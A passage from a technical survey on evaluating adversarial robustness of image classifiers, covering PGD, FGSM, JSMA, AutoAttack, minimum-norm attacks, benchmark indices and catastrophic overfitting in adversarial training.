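The ℓ1 version seems 15 points more robust than the ℓ2 version after seven attack steps, but its lead almost disappears after 1,000 steps. Restarts put the ℓ2 version ahead. On 1,000 test images, 100 restarts of a 500-step attack reduced the ℓ1 version's accuracy from 37.5% to 24.8%, while 1,000 restarts of a 50-step attack reduced the ℓ2 version's only from 35.6% to 34.9%.

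### Predicting which models need a longer attack

Long attacks take a lot of computation, so it would help if a short attack could show which models need a long one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (September 2026) tested this on 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The "budget" in the title is the number of attack steps. The perturbation size was fixed at an ℓ2 norm of 0.25, with pixels between 0 and 1.

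The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked the same 994 images with PGD, first for 10 steps and then for 200. After 10 steps, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had got right before the attack, but after 200 steps this fell to 8.4%. For another vision transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, the figure fell by only 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps.

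For each image, the study records four numbers:

- M, the clean margin, which is the true class's logit minus that of its nearest rival;
- L, the fall in the margin that a linear approximation predicts for the best single step;
- D₁, the actual fall after that step;
- Dₖ, the fall after k steps of PGD, or D₁ if that is larger.

The image survives if M is greater than Dₖ. The study divides the remaining margin by L and splits it into parts:

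(M − Dₖ)/L = λ + κ − 1 − ρ,

where λ = M/L is the margin slack, κ = (L − D₁)/L is the one-step shortfall and ρ = (Dₖ − D₁)/L is the drift. Drift measures how much the iterative attack gained beyond the single step.

Suppose two images both have M = 3 and L = 2, and ten steps of PGD lower both margins by 1.8, to 1.2, so neither image is misclassified. On the first image, the first step alone lowered the margin by the full 1.8, so the drift is 0. On the second, the first step lowered it by only 0.4, so the drift is 0.7. The attack made most of its progress on the second image by changing direction, and more steps may well lower that margin further.

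Drift predicted the share of images lost when the attack ran longer, but the 10-step survival rate did not, as the rank correlations in the table show.

| Measured after 10 steps | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Median drift | 42 encoders | 0.811 |
| Survival rate | 42 encoders | −0.006 |
| Median drift | 11 other encoders | 0.882 |
| Median drift, ℓ∞ budget of 0.375/255 | 42 encoders | 0.819 |
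| Median drift, all 1,000 ImageNet classes | 8 encoders | 0.905 |

Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. If an experimenter could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, picking the 11 with the most drift would find 11 of these 17. Picking the 11 with the highest survival rate would find 5, about as many as a random choice. Testing fewer encoders saves considerable time, because the long attack increased the running time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

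The main correlation is less certain than it would be with 42 independent encoders, because many belong to the same families. Resampling whole families gave a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.95. The study also provides little evidence about defended models. Four robust encoders lost no images at this perturbation size, mainly because their margins were large. The method excludes images whose gradient is practically zero, so it can't detect a defense that makes gradients vanish.

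### Comparing white-box attacks with weaker ones

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, can also run any attack that needs less access. If examples transferred from another network succeed more often than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is failing to find some adversarial examples. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. It can arise when the loss curves sharply around an image, when the probabilities saturate so that the gradients almost vanish, or when the model processes the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Transferred examples avoid the problem because they are computed with a different network's gradients.

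Addepalli and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples show such a reversal. The budget was again 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| FGSM, white-box | 96.9% |
| FGSM, transferred from VGG-19 | 78.7% |
| FGSM, transferred from ResNet-18 | 77.6% |
| BIM, 7 steps, white-box | 0.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 0.0% |

White-box FGSM raised the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by four points, while FGSM examples from other networks lowered it by about 15. Gradient masking affected only the one-step attack, since BIM and PGD used the same network's gradients and fooled it on almost every image. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack succeeded on every image for both this network and an undefended one, but with a smaller mean perturbation on the FGSM-trained network (0.078) than on the undefended one (0.108).

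Another useful comparison is with a gradient-free attack such as SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA on classifiers that compare images with a similarity function, and on two neural networks. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except Laplace RFC, which the paper identifies as a case of gradient masking. The paper's conclusion that the other types have no gradient masking is too strong, because each gradient estimate used only 16 or 32 random samples, and poor estimates alone could have made SPSA weaker.

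An average success rate can hide an attack's failures on individual images, so Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for images that only the weaker attack breaks. Addepalli and colleagues did this for the ℓ2 version of their defense. They tried 100,000 random perturbations on each image that had survived 50-step PGD with 100 restarts, and none succeeded.

This comparison can also miss a weak PGD attack. Gradient-free attacks do badly on models that make random choices while classifying, so they can succeed less often than PGD on those models even when PGD is weak too.

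### Sudden collapse during training

Networks trained on one-step examples often resist PGD for a while and then abruptly lose this resistance, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under multi-step attacks falling to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while FGSM attacks still mostly failed. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network more often. These measurements come from two saves 100 batches apart.

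| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

After the collapse, FGSM's direction is perpendicular to the one PGD finds, so its examples are nearly harmless. The network is then effectively training on clean images, which would explain why its clean accuracy improves.

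A short iterative attack can also miss the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy rose to 86% under three steps of PGD but collapsed under ten. Three steps of size 2/255 add up to only 6/255, which is less than the perturbation budget.

Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the network's parameters that barely affects the training loss. Along the path from a running average of the parameters to the collapsed ones, the loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Training therefore does almost nothing to reverse the drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that controls a network's answer. In this explanation, the network overfits to patterns in the perturbation, much as in label leaking. The two explanations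 may be compatible, since one concerns the parameters and the other concerns what the network responds to.

Known remedies include adding random noise before the FGSM step and adapting the step size. Pan's remedy resets the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's training method collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too.

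Even 50 steps of PGD can be too weak a check. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) tested more than twenty fast training methods, with three runs each. For one method, ELLE, mean CIFAR-10 accuracy was 47.2% under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The standard deviation under AutoAttack was 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give this mean and spread. The same reasoning applied to the 50-step PGD results puts the low run at about 37%, so PGD would have missed almost the whole collapse.

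The benchmark's selection rule may have made this worse. It keeps the version of each network with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images, which favours a version whose gradients mislead PGD. But the rule can also help when a run obviously collapses, by keeping a version from before the collapse. This may be why the benchmark's FGSM-trained networks still had 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas Addepalli and colleagues' had none left under PGD.

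### Sparse attacks on defended models

The same mistake occurs when the budget is a number of changed pixels. On the defended models where JSMA often failed, Brendel and colleagues' ℓ0 attack reached close to 100% success. The two attacks' perturbation sizes also differed widely on models other than the two MNIST networks already compared. The medians below are for untargeted attacks, converted from shares of the image to numbers of changed values.

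| Defended model | JSMA | Brendel and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with a provable defense | 116 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 107 | 7 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, logit pairing | 80 | 3 |

The provable defense and the adversarial training were designed for ℓ∞ changes, so these results don't refute the claims made for those defenses. But on the CIFAR-10 network, JSMA makes it look as if an attacker typically has to change 15 times as many values as necessary.

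Defensive distillation trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a large constant, called the temperature. The network learns to compensate by producing very large logits, so when the temperature is set back to 1 for normal use, the probabilities saturate and their gradients almost vanish. The defense was claimed to give 99.06% accuracy on MNIST against sparse changes of up to 112 pixels, the same cap as in the 2015 JSMA experiment. Carlini and Wagner reduced that accuracy to 3.6% with a better attack.

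Even JSMA does much better on this network when tuned. Brendel and colleagues' targeted JSMA runs changed a median of 95 pixels, which is within the cap of 112. If that median counts failed attempts as infinitely large perturbations, JSMA alone succeeds within the cap on at least half of the images, whereas the original claim was a success rate below 1%.

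## Estimating the whole curve and summarising it in a number

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole success curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack such as PGD has to run again at each ε. AttackBench therefore gives each fixed-budget attack ten runs per image. Under ℓ∞ the search starts at one grey level (1/255) and doubles ε after each failure, or halves it after each success, until it has one budget that fails and one that works. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. An attack that needs 5.3 grey levels fails at 1, 2 and 4 and works at 8, which takes four runs. The remaining six narrow the gap between 4 and 8 to a sixteenth of a grey level. The ten runs share a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so each gets about 100 gradient steps, while a minimum-norm attack can use 1,000 steps in a single search.

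### How minimum-norm attacks search

Gradient descent can't directly search for the smallest perturbation that works, because whether the model is wrong is a yes-or-no condition with no gradient. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways around this. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the perturbation's size plus a weighted loss. If the weight is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary, so the attack has to search for a good weight for each image. Attacks that follow the decision boundary, such as the one by Brendel and colleagues, need fewer steps, but each step involves a harder calculation.

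The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues propose, takes ordinary gradient steps within a budget and adjusts the budget as it goes. Write M for the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and g for the margin's gradient. At each step, FMN first sets ε by one of three rules:

- If it has not yet found an adversarial example, ε becomes the current perturbation's size plus M/‖g‖. For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖g‖ is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.
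- If the current image fools the model, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, and it never exceeds the smallest successful size so far.
- If an earlier image fooled the model but the current one doesn't, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.

It then takes a gradient step that lowers the margin and projects the result back inside ε.

The first rule uses the same linear approximation as FGSM. On the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 0.7, it gives 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, the size at which FGSM starts to work. On a real network this is only a first guess, which the other two rules correct. With γ = 0.05, a success at ε = 4 lowers the budget to 3.8, and a failure at 3.8 raises it to 3.99. FMN gradually reduces γ, so the swings around the boundary get smaller. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with no limit on ε, so the attack can explore before a budget constrains it.

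FMN can still converge to a boundary point that is only locally the closest, so the perturbation size it finds is an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

### Keeping the best result for each image

An experimenter can run several attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image, because the smallest of several upper bounds is still an upper bound. Suppose attack A needs perturbations of 3 and 8 on two images, and attack B needs 7 and 4. At a budget of 5, each attack succeeds on only one image, but together they succeed on both.

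Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, applied this idea at a fixed budget. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with preset settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adapts PGD's step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss while targeting each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm boundary attack with the same nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's scores.

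In its untargeted form, the DLR loss is

−(z_true − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 5, the loss is −3/5 = −0.6. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.6, whereas cross-entropy would saturate and its gradient would vanish. A model therefore can't hide from the DLR loss just by producing very large logits.

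Croce and Hein's results on four CIFAR-10 defences show why the attacks need to differ. The table gives the accuracy remaining under each attack at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defended network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
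| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

FAB failed on every image against the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and so has unreliable gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best there. On Mądry and colleagues' network, which doesn't mask its gradients, the results of the three gradient attacks differed by at most half a point.

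Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD attack with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, but don't consider it the strongest possible attack. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, it is still the standard tool for the RobustBench ranking in 2026.

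AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't measure how small a perturbation would be enough to fool the model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) therefore ran it at several values of ε, on 1,024 images per model. Each extra budget requires another run, and robust models are the slowest to test because more of their images withstand the early attacks and have to go through the later ones. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack under ℓ∞ on 13 defended models and found that it needed between 192 and 6,691 passes per image. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how much further a better attack could lower the accuracy, and that its user can't choose a faster or more thorough version.

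### The area under the curve

To compare attacks over all budgets, Cinà and colleagues measure the area under the robust-accuracy curve,

A = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀,

where ρ(ε) is the robust accuracy at budget ε, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known attack breaks every image. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner and so has a smaller area.

An image that breaks at size d adds to robust accuracy only at budgets below d. The area is therefore the average of d over all images, with two adjustments. Any d above ε₀ counts as ε₀, as does an attack that fails completely, and an image that the model already misclassifies counts as 0.

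The smallest perturbations for the ten images range from 0.5 to 20 and add up to 48.5, so the best possible area is 4.85. If an attack's perturbations are all 20% too large, they range from 0.6 to 24, and cutting the last one to 20 gives an average of 5.42.

The areas of different models aren't directly comparable as measures of an attack, because they depend on clean accuracy and on how robust the model is. AttackBench therefore converts them into an optimality index:

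index = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A_best).

An attack that never succeeds has an area of ρ(0) · ε₀, which gives it an index of 0. The index is 1 for an attack that matches the best known result on every image. In the ten-image example, ρ(0) = 1 and ε₀ = 20, so the attack with sizes 20% too large has an index of (20 − 5.42)/(20 − 4.85) = 0.96.

| Attack on the ten images | Area | Index |
|---|---|---|
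| Always finds the smallest perturbation | 4.85 | 1 |
| Every perturbation 20% too large | 5.42 | 0.96 |
| Perfect on the six easiest images, fails on the other four | 8.95 | 0.73 |
| Never succeeds | 20 | 0 |

The index counts each failure as 20, so it ranks the attack in the third row below the perfect attack, whereas the mean size of successful changes does not.

A single very robust image can distort the index, though. If the hardest image needed a perturbation of 100 instead of 20, ε₀ would be 100, and the attack whose perturbations are always 20% too large would have an index of 0.99. Its relative errors would be the same, but its errors on the easier images would be smaller compared with the longer range.

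The area also doesn't show at which perturbation sizes a model is robust. In the second hypothetical model, every image needs a perturbation of exactly 5, so the best area is 5. This is almost the same as the first model's 4.85, although the two models differ greatly at small budgets. Someone who cares about small perturbations should look at the curve itself.

On a real network, the best known result for each image is only the smallest perturbation size that any tested attack found, so adding a stronger attack can lower every existing score.

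### Which attacks come closest to the best known curve

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. All are untargeted, and nearly all use their default settings. Cinà and colleagues ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test images, and a selection on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. Both groups of networks include undefended and adversarially trained ones. The benchmark saves the best perturbation found at any point in a run, because many implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was smaller.

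The table shows the two highest average indices on CIFAR-10 and the leading attack on ImageNet.

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% | Auto-PGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% | Targeted Auto-PGD |

DDN adjusts its budget during the run, like FMN, but works only under ℓ2 and rescales every perturbation to the full budget. PDPGD balances the perturbation's size against the loss and adjusts that balance as it runs. Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack, leads under ℓ∞ and nearly ties for first under ℓ2, so dividing its steps among ten budgets evidently does little to weaken it.

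None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones normalise the gradient so that its length doesn't determine how far the attack moves. No attack reaches 100%, so even the leader in each norm misses smaller perturbations that others find.

The index also shows when an attack succeeds only by making very large changes. On a k-winners-take-all network under ℓ∞, FAB's original code got 97.4% of images misclassified when perturbation size was unlimited, but its index was 0.8%. This agrees with Croce and Hein's finding that FAB had no effect on the same kind of defence within a budget of about 8/255.

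### What faulty implementations did to the results

Two implementations of the same attack can produce very different curves. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD's original code had an index of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes on the first few perturbation budgets before reaching smaller ones.

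An attack's original code can perform worse than a later reimplementation. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD's original code scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Other implementations crashed. For example, Foolbox's version of FMN failed under ℓ0, and Torchattacks' DeepFool stopped with an error on images with certain labels.

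Some of the low scores in AttackBench look unreliable. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and computed no gradients. Its success rate of 5.2% matches the network's ordinary error rate, so the attack seems to have done nothing. By the formula, its index should be 0, but the table lists 66%. When Cinà and colleagues processed images one at a time instead of in batches, the same program did about as well as the best versions of Auto-PGD, so the problem is probably in how the program and the benchmark handle batches.

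The 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, reports that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD consistently do best, and warns against using library code without checking it. A user can check the code by running it on an undefended network and comparing the curve with AttackBench's published results.

### Curves that cross

Rankings of models change with the perturbation budget because their curves cross. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, the curves of just five CIFAR-10 networks cross several times. In a July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

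In one case, the curve of a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together crosses that of a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of 58.9% and the second 70.3%. At larger budgets the first has the higher robust accuracy, and the area under its whole curve is slightly larger.

Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a budget by comparing each with an imaginary model that matches, on each image, whichever real model is most robust on that image. For each image, they take the largest of the perturbation sizes that their attacks needed on the different models, and they draw the imaginary model's curve from those sizes. A model's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. In the crossing example, the scores are 60.4% and 59.5%.

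A single area still can't measure how robust a model is to all four kinds of perturbation, because a model's rank depends on the norm. Two ResNet-18 networks in the comparison differ mainly in the attacks used to train them. The one trained against ℓ2 attacks ranks first under ℓ2 and twelfth under ℓ∞. The one trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranks ninth under ℓ∞, thirteenth under ℓ2, and nineteenth under ℓ0.

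### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues estimate these curves with groups of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool contains seven attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget during a single run, along with random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. The method divides a total number of passes among them by repeatedly choosing the addition that raises the average index most per pass. If 400 more passes of one attack would raise the index by 2 points and 100 more of another would raise it by 1, the method chooses the second.

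They built the groups using 17 of the 30 models and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. The table gives the number of these 13 models on which the group matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Index, 4,000 passes | Index, 12,000 passes | Accuracy at the usual budget, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

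The strongest result is for ℓ2. The group estimates the whole curve with 4,000 passes, and its index is at least as high as AutoAttack's on 12 of the 13 models. AutoAttack can use about 7,000 passes at a single perturbation budget.

The comparison by index probably favours the new method somewhat. The best known curve comes from its own pool of attacks, which doesn't include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten budgets with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

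The last column has neither problem. Under ℓ2, the group is still stronger than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is stronger by 0.2 points on average, so it remains a good choice for anyone who needs only the standard ℓ∞ figure.

The pool contains only attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't fairly test a defence that hides its gradients. AutoAttack is helped here by Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

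They also suggest a way to reject weak defences early. Extra passes can only lower a model's measured curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new model without further testing. The new model's curve would also be lower after the full 12,000 passes, but this doesn't prove that the model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

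### What FGSM, PGD and JSMA are still good for

FGSM is among the five worst attacks in AttackBench's ℓ∞ ranking, but its index depends strongly on the model. It was 56% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 84% on one trained with a provable defence. A small gap between FGSM's curve and a stronger attack's suggests that the loss is close to linear over the distances that matter.

Plain iterative attacks do much better. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, PGD's average index was about 93%, close to BIM's, so either gives a usable first estimate of the curve. Newer attacks such as Auto-PGD also build on PGD's update, and versions of Auto-PGD get 3,200 of the 4,000 passes in Scionis and colleagues' smallest ℓ∞ group.

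JSMA has no AttackBench score, and Scionis and colleagues also leave it out of their pool. Brendel and colleagues' comparison suggests that it would do poorly even under ℓ1, a norm that suits it fairly well. JSMA's median ℓ1 perturbation was 2.5 times as large as their own attack's on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and 11 times as large on the MNIST one.

JSMA is still useful for reproducing older results and for checking defences tested only against JSMA. Two better attacks, FMN and the one by Brendel and colleagues, can start from an image that already fools the model, so they could take JSMA's successful images and search for smaller perturbations.

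## Why near-total success is hard to reach with small perturbations

An attack can fail on an image for two reasons. Either the image has no adversarial example within the budget, or it has one that the attack misses. Write S(ε) for the attack's measured success rate and S*(ε) for the ideal one. The failure rate then splits into two parts:

1 − S(ε) = [1 − S*(ε)] + [S*(ε) − S(ε)].

A perfect attack breaks eight of the ten example images at a budget of 8. If a real attack breaks six, its failure rate is 40%. Two of its four failures are the images that need budgets of 9 and 20, which no attack can break at a budget of 8. A better attack could break only the other two.

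Nobody knows S*(ε) for a large network, but running a stronger attack on the same network limits how many of an attack's failures can be misses and how many can be images with no adversarial example within ε. In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment at ε = 16, BIM failed on about 33% of images and the least-likely-class method on about 1%, so at least 32 of BIM's 33 points were misses. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack, FGSM at 8/255 left 56.1% of all images correctly classified and AutoAttack left 44.0%. At least 12 of FGSM's 56 points were therefore misses, but up to 44 may be images with no adversarial example that close.

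Sometimes we can put an upper limit on a model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack without running another attack. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. A perturbation that large can turn every image the same grey. With ten equally common classes, this would leave accuracy at 10% at most, so at least 60 of the 70 percentage points would be due to the weakness of FGSM.

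The best attacks miss few of the adversarial examples known to exist under ℓ∞. Across the 30 defended models that Scionis and colleagues tested, AutoAttack's optimality index was between 98.3% and 99.9% under ℓ∞ but fell as low as 93.7% under ℓ2. The index compares an attack with the best result known for each image, so it doesn't account for adversarial examples that every attack misses.

### The most distant images set the budget

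The shape of S*(ε) depends on how much the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation varies from image to image. In the ten-image example, a budget of 2 is enough for half the images, but the last one needs 20.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports attack success rates with two quite different spreads for networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The rates are calculated only over images that the networks classified correctly before the attack.

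| Data | Budget (ℓ∞) | Accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 87% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 18% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 1% | 99% |
| MNIST | 0 | 98% | 0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91% | 7% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15% | 85% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeds on about four fifths of the images with a budget of 16/255, and the attacker has to double the budget to succeed on nearly all the rest. On MNIST, more than three quarters of the images need a perturbation between 0.3 and 0.4. The attack may not find the smallest perturbation that works, so the true sizes may be smaller than these curves show. The 53% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is also higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with 20 steps of PGD, so the later attack was probably weaker or the network different.

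When the success rate rises steeply with perturbation size, an attack that has begun to work needs only a slightly larger perturbation to reach near-total success, but it needs a much larger one if the curve has a long tail. The median perturbation size doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Hard targets

Some images are hard to push into any wrong class, as Papernot and colleagues found for the digits 0, 2 and 8. Targeted attacks are also harder because some wrong classes are much further from the original image than others.

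A targeted attack has to close the gap between the true class's logit and the target's. Under a linear approximation, the ℓ∞ perturbation size needed is the gap divided by the ℓ1 norm of its gradient. Suppose an image has three wrong classes with gaps of 2, 6 and 12, and each gap's gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 100. The perturbations needed are then 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, or about 5, 15 and 31 grey levels. With a limit of 8/255, a perfect untargeted attack succeeds on this image, but a perfect targeted attack has a success rate of only 33% over all targets, because two of the three need perturbations larger than the limit.

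Real networks show such gaps too. On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack in Carlini and Wagner's comparison needed an ℓ∞ change about three times as large for the hardest target class as for the easiest. A targeted attack can therefore reach a 100% success rate only if the perturbation budget is large enough for the hardest target class of the hardest image.

### What a single step gets wrong

FGSM's failures come from relying on a linear approximation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* measures the approximation's error on each image with two quantities, the margin slack λ and the one-step shortfall κ. The one-step attack fails on an image when λ + κ is greater than 1.

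For the image whose margin along FGSM's direction is 1 − 3ε + 2ε², the approximation predicts a fall of 1.2 at ε = 0.4. This gives λ = 1/1.2 = 0.83, so the approximation predicts that the attack succeeds. The margin actually falls by only 0.88, which is 0.32 less than predicted, so κ = 0.32/1.2 = 0.27. The sum λ + κ is 1.10, which is greater than 1, so the attack fails.

An iterative attack recovers from such errors mainly by changing direction. Across 600 saved perturbations, the extra fall from taking ten PGD steps instead of one had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the part of the gain at right angles to the first direction. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that some PGD perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and that agreement with that gradient got worse as the perturbations grew.

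The same measurements help to decide which part of the failure rate an image belongs to. On one vision transformer, the study compared images that had similar margin slack and whose margins had fallen about as much as the approximation predicted after ten steps of PGD. Where the first step had produced most of that fall, 91.7% of the images survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% where the first step had fallen well short and later steps had made up the difference. An image that withstands a short attack is therefore much more likely to be a miss if the attack had to change direction to lower the margin that far.

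### What JSMA can't undo

JSMA makes a different kind of error because it never reverses a change. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.95 and the cap allows changes to two pairs of pixels. Pair A alone lowers the margin by 0.6, while pairs B and C each lower it by 0.5. B and C act independently, so changing both lowers the margin by 1.0, which is enough. But JSMA changes A first because A has the largest effect on its own. A's effect overlaps with those of B and C, so adding either one lowers the margin by only 0.9 in total, and the attack fails.

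JSMA takes A first because A looks best, but neither pair that includes A is enough, so the attack fails even though an adversarial example exists within the cap. An attack that could swap A out after adding B would find it.

The effect of JSMA's lack of backtracking is hard to separate from its other weaknesses. Combey and colleagues cut JSMA's failure rate on MNIST from 13% to 2% or less just by scoring the pixels better, and their variants don't backtrack either. Early mistakes that only backtracking could repair therefore accounted for at most about two percentage points of failure on those digits. Such mistakes may matter more on defended networks, where derivatives predict the effect of a full-range change very poorly.

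Backtracking doesn't remove all the misses. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared its own attack, GRS, with the standard ensemble of sparse attacks. Across all the paper's CIFAR-10 settings combined, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. On four defended ImageNet models, the counts were 90 and 60.

### Undefended networks are the exception

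On an ordinary network, an untargeted iterative attack reaches near-total success with small perturbations because almost every image lies very close to a wrong class that the attack can find. In Dong and colleagues' 2019 benchmark, BIM reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255, and the median perturbation it needed was about half a grey level.

Whether people can see a perturbation in this range depends on its size. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured the visibility of perturbations at 8/255, a budget 16 times as large as half a grey level. It used LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person and is 0 for identical images. The attacked images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the same image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper describes the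 change as small but not invisible, because it is noticeable in a minority of images on close inspection.

One-step attacks can also get close to total success if they are untargeted and the perturbation is large. FGSM at ε = 0.3, which changes pixels by up to 76 grey levels, cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, a success rate of about 94%. But with a random target class, FGSM failed on about half of Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 images, whatever the perturbation size.

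Against undefended networks, the attacks that matter most can reach near-total success with small perturbations, but weak attacks and attacks with hard goals can't.

### What adversarial training changed in 2017

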